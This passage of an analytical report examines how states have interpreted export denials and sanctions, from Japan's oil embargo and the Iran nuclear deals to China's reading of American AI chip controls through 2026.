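| Japan, 1938 to June 1941 | Containment | No | Lower-grade American fuel | US fleet at Hawaii from 1940 | No, conduct in China | Yes, in China | Yes |
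| Japan, July to December 1941 | Strangulation, then preparation for attack | Yes, oil | Only by conquest | Build-up in the Philippines and Malaya | Yes, if "China" included Manchuria | Yes, in China | Yes |
| Soviet Union, 1949–80 | Containment | No | Own industry, theft, other sellers | NATO rearmament | Rarely any demand | No, until Afghanistan | Yes |
| Soviet Union, 1981–83 | Containment, alongside a fear of attack | No | As before | New missiles, naval exercises | Partly, control of Poland | Yes, in Afghanistan | Yes |
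| China, 1960 | Unfriendly act | No, but factories stood half built | Own engineers, slowly | No | Partly, party doctrine | No | Yes |
| Iran, 1980–2002 | Containment | Weapons and spare parts, in the 1980s | Black market, other suppliers | US Navy in the Gulf | Partly, in Khamenei's view | With Iraq until 1988 | Seldom |
| Iran, 2003–25 | Containment, alongside a fear of attack | Reactor fuel in 2009–10 | Own centrifuges | Invasion of Iraq, sabotage, killings | Partly, in Khamenei's view | Not until June 2025 | At times |
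| India, 1974–2008 | Containment | Reactor fuel, of minor importance | Own reactors and engines, French fuel | None tied to the denial | No, though it concerned nuclear weapons | Briefly, with Pakistan | Yes |

Target states feared strangulation when they depended on imports of a bulk material, such as oil or grain, and could not replace enough of it. Japan is the clearest case. It was fighting in China throughout, but spoke urgently of ruin only after its oil imports stopped. War made the shortage worse, since armies burn fuel quickly. Italy and Germany expected shortages during wars they chose to fight.

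A dwindling stock did not always lead the target to attack the state responsible. During its war with Iraq, Iran could not get parts for the American weapons that the Shah had bought. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* reports that only 12 of its 500 helicopters still worked when the war ended. Iran clashed with the US Navy in 1987 and 1988, but over shipping in the Gulf. It bought what it could from other countries, and a war with the United States would not have brought it any helicopter parts, just as India could not have obtained a cryogenic engine by conquest. Japan, by contrast, could seize oilfields. Whether the target can take by force what it can no longer buy therefore seems to matter as much as how fast its stock is falling.

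Japan in late 1941, the Soviet Union in the early 1980s and Iran from 2003 feared attack when the denying side had deployed, or was preparing to deploy, forces that could threaten their territory or leaders. American bombers were arriving in the Philippines, Pershing missiles were due in West Germany, and American troops had just taken Baghdad. There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a refusal to sell would have caused the fear by itself. Military moves alone were not enough either, since Italy faced British warships but did not treat the sanctions as the start of an invasion.

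The remaining features distinguish the cases less clearly. Nearly all of them had a private channel, including Japan's, where the ambassadors were still in talks when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Japan was already at war in both its calm and desperate periods. The denying state's demand mattered mainly because it affected whether the target could end the denial by complying. Japan's leaders calculated their oil reserves in July 1941, months before they argued about Manchuria, but their beliefs about what Washington wanted helped convince them that giving way was worse than fighting.

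These comparisons can only suggest causes, because the ten rows come from seven countries, periods within the same country are not independent, and anyone filling in the cells already knows how each case ended. The table also leaves out nuclear weapons, which gave the Soviet Union, and later India, a reason not to fight over denial and made an attack on them less likely.

### Counting sanctions and military disputes

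Political scientists have looked for a link between sanctions and conflict in much larger samples. Most of the sanctions they count do not deny technology, since the category also covers tariffs, aid cuts and travel bans. They usually measure conflict by militarized disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting.

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, studied the years 1948 to 1998 and found that military force becomes significantly more likely after a sanction, especially one imposed by a democracy. They argue that elected governments design sanctions to do little harm to their own voters, so the target doubts their resolve. But these governments have also committed themselves publicly and find it hard to back down. If this is right, the danger is that the target underestimates the resolve behind the denial. *Signals or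 substitutes*, a 2016 Stanford dissertation, supports the first part of this argument, on the grounds that a leader willing to fight can threaten force directly, so choosing sanctions suggests reluctance.

*What Economic Sanctions Signal* (Venteicher 2009) reports that between 1971 and 2000, the state that imposed a sanction began a militarized dispute with its target, while the sanction was in force or within a year, in 183 of 639 cases (29%). Among all pairs of states in the data, a dispute began in only about 0.6% of years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many sanctions lasted several years, but the gap is very large.

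Most of the link between sanctions and military disputes disappears once Venteicher controls for distance, alliances, military power, trade, democracy and the time since the two states last clashed. For 1990 to 2000, one of the two statistical models implies that a sanction raised the odds of a dispute by about 30%. The estimate for 1971 to 1989 is similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect. When the United States imposed the sanction, the odds were roughly four times higher in the earlier period and three times higher in the later one. A state under American sanctions therefore had more reason to worry than most, though a dispute could mean no more than a show of force.

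After the Cold War, the share of disputes that followed a sanction rose from 10% to 40%, and Venteicher concludes from this that states increasingly used sanctions as a step towards force. For a target judging the risk of attack, the relevant figure is the share of sanctions that led to disputes, which fell from 47% to 21%. Sanctions had become so common that each one was a weaker warning. Both figures count only disputes that the sanctioning state began, so they help show whether a target was right to fear attack but exclude cases like Japan's, in which an embargo drove the target to strike first.

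The main weakness of all these studies is that governments impose sanctions where conflict is already likely, so sanctions can appear to cause disputes even when they have no effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs of states are bitter rivals with a 30% chance of a dispute, while the other 900 get on well and have a 1% chance. If governments impose sanctions in 50 of the rival pairs and 9 of the friendly ones, and the sanctions have no effect, disputes will still occur in about 26% of the pairs with sanctions and 2.5% of those without.

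Drezner (1998) argues in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* that senders that expect frequent conflict are more willing to use sanctions, which gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Venteicher's data fit it. Of the 73 previously threatened sanctions that led to a dispute, none came from a sender with weak commitment to the issue, and 46 came from senders with strong commitment. The quarrel itself may have produced both the sanction and the fight. The statistical controls cannot fully remove this problem because they do not measure how bitter the current quarrel is.

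Threats create a further bias because targets that care little about an issue often give in when threatened, so senders mainly impose sanctions on the stubborn ones. Venteicher cites a later study by Drezner in which American threats over environmental rules succeeded 92% of the time without sanctions. Di Lonardo and Tyson, in *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, call such selection problems "insurmountable" for measuring whether sanctions work.

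A target of sanctions may also have to fear attack by states that did not impose them. *Sanctioning Violence* (Peterson and Drury, 2011) examined pairs of states from 1914 to 2000 and found that sanctioned countries were more likely to face military disputes begun by third parties, particularly when the sanctioning state was a large democracy. It argues that sanctions make violence against the target more acceptable. Iraq's invasion of Iran in September 1980, while American sanctions over the hostages were in force, fits the pattern. But such disputes may have other causes, since a country that has quarrelled with one powerful state has often quarrelled with its neighbours too. Iraq had a border dispute with Iran and wanted to exploit the chaos of its revolution.

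Newer theoretical work suggests that sanctions can also prevent wars. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) models a state that would otherwise attack a rising rival before it grew too strong. Sanctions can slow the rival's rise enough to make the attack unnecessary. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, sanctions that are too weak fail to hold the rival back, while overly severe ones may lead it to arm faster or strike first. The arms embargo on Iran in the 1980s is cited as one successful case between these extremes.

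Iran's later history would count as a case where denial failed because it was too weak, and Japan's in 1941 as one where it failed because it was too severe. These cases are much easier to classify in hindsight than they were at the time, as Dean Acheson's misjudgement of Japan shows.

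## Which signals made escalation less likely?

Senders have most clearly lowered the risk of escalation by telling the target what would end the denial, then ending it when the target complied. Iran limited its nuclear programme under such terms in 2013 and 2015, and expanded it after the United States abandoned them. The evidence is thinner for five other practices: limiting the scope of a denial, leaving the target a substitute, talking privately before announcing anything, trading relief in small steps, and keeping denial separate from military moves.

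### Why threats undermine promises

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) argues that targets often defy threats they believe because of an "assurance dilemma": the more a sender does to make its threat credible, the harder it is for the target to believe that complying will end the pressure. Senders show they are serious by recruiting allies, passing laws and moving troops. But then each ally has to agree to stop, the legislature may refuse to repeal its law, and the troops are in place to attack a target that has just made a concession.

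In the Arvian case, suppose that Arvia loses 30 if it goes without Belmark's bearings and 10 if it meets Belmark's demand. If Arvia sees an even chance that sales will resume once it complies, its expected loss from complying is 10 plus half of 30, or 25. That is less than 30, so it complies. Belmark then persuades its neighbours to join the ban, which doubles Arvia's loss from the ban to 60. Arvia sees only a one-in-ten chance that all of them would ever lift it. Its expected loss from complying is now 10 plus nine tenths of 60, or 64. That is more than 60, so Arvia defies the harsher ban.

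Pauly tests the idea on four countries that faced pressure over nuclear weapons: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In the 1980s, South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving way because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. The evidence on Iraq is unusually direct because American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons by 1992 but admitted to its past work only gradually. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on those weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating in August 1998, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq that December.

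Iran's behaviour in 2003 counts against the theory, as Pauly acknowledges. With American troops in Iraq, Tehran halted much of its weapons work even though Washington had offered it no assurance. This could still be rational, since a large enough threatened loss can justify concessions for even a small chance of avoiding it. Iran also hedged by continuing some of the research in secret.

### The Oman talks and the interim deal

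President Obama began with friendly gestures in 2009, recording a greeting for the Iranian new year, writing twice to Ayatollah Khamenei and holding off on new sanctions, but Iran turned down a proposed nuclear fuel swap. Washington and its allies then applied much more pressure. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and Iran's economy shrank by 9% between 2012 and 2014. Assurances alone therefore cannot explain what followed.

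In the summer of 2012, two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, secretly met an Iranian delegation in Oman. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, followed in March 2013. That June, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who had campaigned for sanctions relief. In August the Americans offered to consider allowing very limited enrichment under tight monitoring, and by October the two sides had a draft. The talks stayed secret through eight rounds.

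Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) announced an interim deal in Geneva on 24 November 2013. In their *Joint Statement* (2013), the EU's foreign policy chief, Catherine Ashton, and Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, described the first step as "initial reciprocal measures". E3+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) sets them out:

| What Iran agreed to do | What the six powers agreed to do |
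|---|---|
| Stop enriching uranium above 5% | Suspend sanctions on petrochemicals, gold, precious metals and the car industry |
| Dilute half its 20% uranium and keep the rest as oxide for reactor fuel | Stop trying to cut Iran's oil sales further, and release some of its oil money held abroad |
| Make no further advances at Natanz, Fordow and Arak | Impose no new nuclear-related sanctions |
| Give inspectors daily access to Natanz and Fordow, and some access to centrifuge workshops | License spare parts for airliners, and open a payment channel for food, medicine and student fees |

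The deal had a renewable six-month term, and the parties renewed it twice. Both sides made concessions that they could mostly reverse. Iran kept its centrifuges and some of its enrichment research, while most sanctions stayed in force. Iran gained access to about $7 billion of its frozen money between January and November 2014. Both sides also carried out their commitments over the same six months, which avoided the dispute over timing that had caused the fuel swap to fail.

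The plan also described the intended final agreement, which would lift all nuclear-related sanctions and include help with modern power reactors. Once that agreement had run its full term, the powers would treat Iran like any other country without nuclear weapons.

### The 2015 accord

In the final accord of 14 July 2015, Iran agreed to remove two thirds of its centrifuges, enrich to no more than 3.67%, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and redesign the Arak reactor. In return the powers lifted their nuclear-related sanctions.

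The 2015 nuclear accord with Iran also replaced the ban on nuclear sales with a licensing system. For ten years, states had to apply to the UN Security Council to sell Iran listed nuclear or dual-use goods, and a working group of the accord's members reviewed each application. Iran could now lawfully buy what it had once sought on the black market, and its former opponents could see what it was buying. Suppliers submitted only a few dozen proposals in the first years, so the system mattered more for the principle it established than for the equipment Iran obtained through it.

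Iranian negotiators worried that Washington would lift a nuclear sanction and then reimpose it over terrorism or missiles. The text of the nuclear deal forbade this, and Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2015) reproduces a related promise not to introduce discriminatory rules "in lieu of the sanctions". The negotiators then had to decide which sanctions were nuclear. The United States had cut off Iran's central bank partly for money laundering, although its real target was the nuclear programme. The United States kept the money-laundering label, but the bank regained its foreign assets and its connection to the international payments network.

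Congress could also have wrecked the accord. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could undo it with "the stroke of a pen". Obama did not have the votes to repeal the sanctions laws, but he could suspend them with waivers. In May he accepted a law that let Congress reject the accord by a fixed date and otherwise allowed it to stand. Richard Nephew, a US sanctions official, recalled that the Iranians asked what would happen if a Republican became president. The Americans replied that agreements tended to last and that a president who broke this one would face criticism abroad.

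Pauly concludes that these arrangements persuaded Iran to sign. His interviews were mostly with American officials, many of whom were defending the accord, and Iran's records remain closed apart from files that Israeli agents stole. Rouhani's election and the American concession on enrichment also helped. But the secret talks had begun before the election, and Washington had hinted as early as 2006 that Iran might keep some enrichment, so neither fully explains the timing.

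### What the American exit cost

Separating the nuclear dispute from the others made the Iran nuclear accord possible but left Washington's complaints about missiles and armed groups unsettled. President Trump's officials gave those complaints as reasons for leaving the accord in 2018, and afterwards listed twelve demands that covered far more than the nuclear programme.

The new sanctions hurt Iran more than the old ones had. Iran's oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day when it was making concessions in 2013–15. In 2020 they fell below half a million, yet Iran refused to talk and enriched more uranium. This comparison is the best evidence that harsher sanctions did not make up for a broken promise, although the twelve demands also gave Iran more reasons to refuse.

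In 2021 the Biden administration tried to revive the Iran nuclear accord. Negotiators had settled most of the technical questions when Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". The talks broke off that June. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that targets judge a promise by the sender's power and its reputation for restraint. In their survey experiments, a record of breaking bargains made later promises less believable. The United States was powerful, but leaving the accord in 2018 had given it a poor reputation for restraint with Iran. Israel's attack during the 2025 talks must have made that reputation worse.

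### Libya's bargain and its end

Muammar Qaddafi's government in Libya had been trying to get a nuclear weapon since 1970. It was also under sanctions for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to end the UN sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects. American sanctions would remain until it also gave up its weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. Qaddafi saw that a concession brought relief from sanctions before he had to decide whether to give up the weapons programmes.

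Secret talks on Libya's weapons began in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi suspected a trap, and his officials denied having a nuclear programme. In October American and British intelligence officers seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. They showed the evidence to Libya's intelligence chief rather than announcing the seizure, and inspectors were in the country within two weeks. Pauly argues that their discretion reassured Qaddafi that they weren't looking for a pretext for war. Qaddafi also learned that a confession would tell them little they didn't already know.

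On 13 December American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Qaddafi then hesitated to disarm, although the Bush administration later suggested that the capture had frightened him into it. He agreed only after Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned to promise a positive response. Libya announced its decision on 19 December. The invasion of Iraq probably made Qaddafi more willing to bargain, but Saddam's capture almost stopped him from completing the deal.

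Washington lifted most of its sanctions on Libya and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. That year Britain and Libya promised in writing not to use force against each other. Qaddafi kept his side of the nuclear bargain, but when he turned his army on an uprising in 2011, British, American and other NATO aircraft attacked his army, and rebels killed him that October. The intervening governments said they were protecting civilians, which the 2003 bargain had not covered, but that distinction would hardly reassure a government considering disarmament. According to Pauly, none of Obama's senior advisers seems to have raised the bargain at the main meeting about intervening. A few junior staff warned that countries such as Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons.

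Khamenei drew that conclusion in March 2011, when he told a crowd that Qaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and delivered it to the West. In 2018, after Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea, the North Korean government said the Americans had "coaxed" Libya to disarm and then "swallowed it up by force".

Both governments had reason to say this whether or not Libya had changed their minds, and North Korea had already tested its first bomb in 2006. Iran signed two nuclear agreements after Qaddafi's death, so his fate did not make Western assurances worthless. But both agreements let Iran keep its enrichment plants, whereas Libya had given up everything.

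### Does reassurance look like weakness?

Officials who distrust assurances fear that the target will take an offer of relief as a sign that the sender is tiring, or will use talks to gain time. Libya's conduct is good evidence for their view. In 2001 or 2002 it paid A. Q. Khan, who had also supplied Iran, between $100 million and $200 million for a centrifuge plant, although it had been talking secretly to Washington. Centrifuge parts bound for Libya were seized in October 2003, seven months after the weapons talks began. Talks with the Europeans likewise gave Iran time to work on its conversion plant, and Obama's restraint in 2009 brought no concessions.

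In these cases the target used the time to keep building, but there is little sign that an assurance made it bolder, since Libya and Iran had been building before anyone offered them relief. The 2013 interim deal with Iran froze the most worrying work during the talks. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, a policy brief about a different rivalry, Pauly argues that reassurance complements deterrence and need not replace it. A promise to stop the pressure if the target complies also assumes that the pressure will continue if it doesn't.

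The objection is stronger when relief gives the target money. Iran's economy grew by 13.4% in 2016, and nothing in the accord stopped its government from spending the proceeds on missiles or allied militias. A sender has to decide whether to accept that risk in exchange for a limit on the most dangerous programme.

### Grading the six practices

Below, a practice is graded well supported if several cases agree and the target's behaviour changed when the sender stopped using it. It is graded suggestive if some cases fit but have other plausible explanations, and untested if no sender has tried it in a way that allows its effect to be judged.

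There is good evidence that **stating what would end the denial, and keeping to it,** made escalation less likely. Libya surrendered the Lockerbie suspects under clear terms, and Iran kept to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal until after the United States withdrew. Iraq stopped cooperating once its leaders decided that compliance would change nothing. Clear terms help only if the target can accept them. In the main counterexample, Japan in November 1941, Washington dropped its draft of a temporary accord and sent broader terms that Tokyo took as a demand for submission.

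There is suggestive evidence that **limiting scope and exempting civilian uses** made escalation less likely. Japan called the American fuel ban of 1940 unfriendly but did not talk of ruin while it could still buy lower grades. However, Japanese forces could use much of that fuel in aircraft, so the exemption also defeated the purpose of the ban. Exemptions can also fail to keep legal trade going. After 2015 many foreign companies stayed out of Iran even where trade was legal, because they had seen others pay billions of dollars in American fines. Nephew later regretted that Washington had encouraged the belief that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were behind every business.

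**Leaving a substitute open** may also have made escalation less likely. Moscow bought Argentine grain after the American embargo of 1980, India ran its Tarapur reactors on French fuel, and neither came close to fighting over the lost American supply. But the Soviet Union found its substitute against Washington's wishes, so the grain case shows how a substitute helps the target's supplies but little about how the target reads a sender that offers one. A substitute also weakens the denial, so senders usually try to block it.

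Some evidence suggests that **talking privately** helps end a denial. The Oman talks and the Libyan bargain both depended on it, and in 1962 Robert Kennedy secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey while the Soviet Union was deciding whether to withdraw its own from Cuba. Secrecy kept out people who might have wrecked the talks, but it did not win them over. Bolton, whom British officials had pressed to exclude from the Libyan negotiations, was national security adviser when the United States left the Iran accord. Private talks have hardly been tested as a way to introduce a new denial. Roosevelt hinted to the Japanese ambassador that oil might stop, but only two days before the freeze and as a threat.

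**Trading relief in small reciprocal steps** may have made escalation less likely, though the evidence is only suggestive and comes mainly from the 2013 interim deal with Iran. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar approach, in which rivals reduce tension through a series of limited concessions, each inviting the other side to match it. Small steps are also easy to reverse. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees, and the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to Qatar. The next month Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States had the money frozen again before Iran had spent any of it.

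**Keeping denial apart from military moves** may also have made escalation less likely. Fear of attack was strongest where the denying state was also moving forces, and India, which faced no such moves, showed little of it. The Iran talks fit this pattern less well, because the United States had aircraft ready in the Gulf and was improving a bomb that could reach the buried plant at Fordow. But Washington kept the threat under its own control by refusing Israel the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it wanted for a strike, and by sending so many senior visitors there that an attack would have embarrassed both governments. By Pauly's account, Iran began serious talks only after the prospect of an Israeli strike had faded in 2012, although the European oil embargo came in the same year and may also have pushed Iran to negotiate. In none of these cases did a state tighten a denial while visibly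 pulling its forces back, so nobody knows how much that would calm a frightened target.

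## How has China read the restrictions on AI chips?

Chinese leaders mostly describe the American chip rules as containment, and their long-term spending suggests they believe this. From month to month, they have treated the rules more like a trade dispute, responding with their own restrictions and suspending them when talks went well. Little that they have said or done since 2022 suggests they see the rules as preparation for an attack. But the evidence is limited to speeches, published articles and visible actions, and no minutes of Chinese leaders discussing the chip rules are publicly known.

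### What the rules restrict

Training a large AI model means multiplying huge tables of numbers for weeks or months. Developers connect tens of thousands of processors, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, that each do thousands of these calculations at once. Each chip has to calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with its memory and neighbouring chips. Older chips can do the same work, but the developer needs more of them, more electricity and more time. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the best chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, so a few governments can stop most of the supply.

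On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, began requiring licences to sell chips to China if they exceeded set speeds for calculation and data exchange. It also restricted Chinese factories' access to the machinery and American staff they needed to make such chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test, so slowing the exchange no longer exempted a chip. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the limits on chipmaking machinery and added limits on fast memory. A law firm's summary, *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), reports that BIS blacklisted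 140 more companies and other organisations at the same time.

Washington has also loosened the rules. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration never enforced. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, but it allowed them again in July. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further in January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial for certain better chips with case-by-case review. One condition caps sales to China and Macau at 50% of the number sold to American users.

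A Chinese official could read this record as containment, because the rules have tightened overall since 2022. The official could also conclude from the reversals of 2025 and 2026 that Washington will trade chips for something else.

### What Chinese leaders say

The Chinese phrase *qia bozi*, usually translated as "chokepoint", literally means gripping someone by the neck. It became common in 2018, after Washington banned American firms from supplying the telecoms company ZTE, which had to halt its main operations within weeks. *Science and Technology Daily*, an official newspaper, then ran a series on 35 technologies that China could not make well enough, starting with the machines that print chips. That May, President Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists that core technologies could not be asked for, bought or begged for. Although the phrase suggests strangulation, the newspaper used it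 for a list of engineering problems that could be worked through one by one.

The day after BIS issued the October 2022 rules, a foreign ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of abusing export controls to keep its "sci-tech hegemony". Eight days later, Xi told the Communist Party congress that outside attempts to suppress and contain China could escalate at any time. Party officials had spent months drafting that speech, so the chip rules are very unlikely to have inspired it. Chinese leaders already believed that outside powers were trying to contain China, and the rules confirmed that belief.

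Xi made his bluntest remark on 6 March 2023, when he told business delegates in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. "Encirclement" refers to alliances and bases more than to chips. American fighters had shot down a Chinese balloon a month earlier, and the Philippines had just given American forces access to more bases. China's economy had also grown by only 3% in 2022, and blaming foreigners suited Xi when he was facing worried businesspeople. The next day the foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned of "conflict and confrontation" if Washington did not change course.

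Xi used milder and more conditional language with Biden. According to the Chinese account of their meeting in November 2023, he said stifling China's technology would deprive its people of their right to development. In a call in April 2024, he said China would not "sit back and watch" if Washington insisted on stifling its technology. Beijing published both remarks, so they are closer to diplomatic notes than to private statements.

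### Strategists, soldiers and the missing papers

Chinese specialists have disagreed about how much the restrictions hurt. In January 2022 a Peking University institute headed by Wang Jisi, a leading expert on the United States, published a study of technological competition. It concluded that a technological break would harm both countries and that China would, for now, lose more. The study disappeared from the institute's website within days. If unwelcome estimates can disappear, the articles that stay online will make Chinese experts look more united than they are.

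Chen Wenling, an economist at a state-backed research centre, came closest to the strangulation reading. She said in May 2022 that if the West imposed sanctions on China as destructive as those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan and "seize TSMC". A government that feared strangulation might reason this way, but Chen had no say in military planning, and the sanctions she described went far beyond any chip rule.

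China's armed forces were worried about technology before 2022. The country's 2019 defence white paper warned of risks from "technology surprise and growing technological generation gap". Officers who write about future wars expect computing power, data and algorithms to help decide them, so the chip rules restrict something they consider important. For a 2024 study, Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, read dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare and found defence experts listing technical weaknesses in China's forces. Officers may privately believe that Washington is weakening China before a war over Taiwan, but they seldom publish such views without approval, so their silence is weak evidence that they don't hold them.

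The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Xi had privately told Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, that Washington was trying to goad China into attacking Taiwan. He reportedly said that he would not take the bait and that a war with the United States would destroy much of what China had achieved. If the report is accurate, the remark suggests that Xi believed Washington wanted China to start a war, though he was speaking to a European leader whom he hoped to draw away from the United States. The report does not connect the remark with chips.

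### What China did

China began spending on its own chips long before the United States restricted them. A state fund for the industry started in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a second followed in 2019 with 204 billion. The third, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two together. The spending suggests that Beijing expected the restrictions to last. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other fields.

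China's short-term responses look different. The last column of the table gives the reading that best fits its conduct, which is not always the one its spokesmen gave.

| Date | American restriction | What China did next | Reading its conduct fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and the machines to make them | Complained to the World Trade Organization two months later | Trade dispute |
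| October 2023 | Extension to the slower chips made for China | Required licences for graphite exports three days later | Unfriendly act |
| December 2024 | More machinery, fast memory, 140 blacklistings | Banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States the next day | Unfriendly act |
| September 2025 | Extension of the blacklist to companies' subsidiaries | Extended its rare-earth controls to goods made abroad ten days later, then suspended them in a truce | Trade dispute |
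| November 2026 | Licences for renting chips to Chinese companies | Threatened countermeasures, then prolonged the suspension of its mineral ban | Trade dispute |

The short intervals make most of these moves look like retaliation. The timing of the graphite rule may be a coincidence, since ministries take months to draft such measures. China had also imposed export licensing on gallium and germanium in the summer of 2023 without a new American chip rule to respond to, although the Netherlands had just restricted sales of chipmaking machines.

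The short-term bargaining and the long-term spending are compatible. A government that expects Washington to keep the best chips from it indefinitely can still bargain over tariffs, minerals and the next rule.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H20 chip is the best evidence that it does not see the controls as strangulation. When Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and the Financial Times reported that they later told large companies to stop buying Nvidia's products for the Chinese market. Japan bought all the American fuel it could before 1941, but China turned down some of the chips it had complained of losing. China may have been bargaining for better chips, but a government that expected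 its economy to collapse without them would probably not have taken that risk.

### Washington on the receiving end

The United States depends on China for minerals much as China depends on the United States for chips. According to the Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), China accounts for 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in chips and military radars.

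In July 2023 the US Commerce Department responded to the first mineral controls, on gallium and germanium, in language a Chinese spokesman might have used. It said that it firmly opposed the controls and that they showed the need to diversify supplies.

The controls on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, alarmed Washington much more. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven of them and for magnets containing them. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it could not get enough magnets. On 9 October China added five more metals and claimed control over foreign goods containing at least 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. It also said it would generally refuse licences for foreign military users. Fighter aircraft, missiles and submarines contain rare-earth magnets, so this closely resembled Belmark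 refusing the bearings for Arvia's fighter engines.

Trump wrote that China was becoming "very hostile" and threatened an extra 100% tariff and export controls on critical software. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that China had "pointed a bazooka" at the industrial base of the free world. But Bessent was negotiating with Beijing at the time, and on 30 October Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. A historian who relied on the rhetoric alone might wrongly conclude that Washington expected an attack. The Pentagon had meanwhile become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine. Washington was also bargaining with Beijing while funding a long-term substitute for Chinese supplies.

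Each government thought the other had escalated first. Chinese officials pointed to the US rule on subsidiaries in September, and American officials to the scale of China's controls in October. Each also described its own controls as protection. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry's think tank, says China's mineral controls safeguard national security, and BIS justifies the chip rules the same way. This is a mild form of the security dilemma, in which neither side believes its own controls should frighten anyone.

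Under the truce, China suspended the October rare-earth controls and, until 27 November 2026, its ban on selling gallium and the other minerals to the United States. Washington reduced tariffs and suspended the rule on subsidiaries. The main chip rules stayed in force, as did the part of China's 2024 order that bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users.

Smaller disputes continued during the truce. In August 2026 China retaliated against American measures on drones, forced labour and other matters. Its countermeasures included tightening export controls on drone parts and blacklisting six American organisations, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the response restrained.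 In September, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, the two governments extended the truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, to 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted to see whether they could reach "a bigger deal". He said China was keeping its promise to buy soybeans but falling short on other farm goods.

### The rule on renting chips

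Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power, and smuggled chips another 7%.

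BIS released a rule against such rentals on 16 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires. It makes three main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if they know that it will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Companies with a Chinese parent count too. BIS will judge applications case by case.
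- Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
- Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to show foreign factories that their designs are not controlled AI chips.

The rule also formally cancels most of the worldwide licensing system of January 2025. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, because BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. A data centre that already serves Chinese customers on a large scale has 90 days to get a licence.

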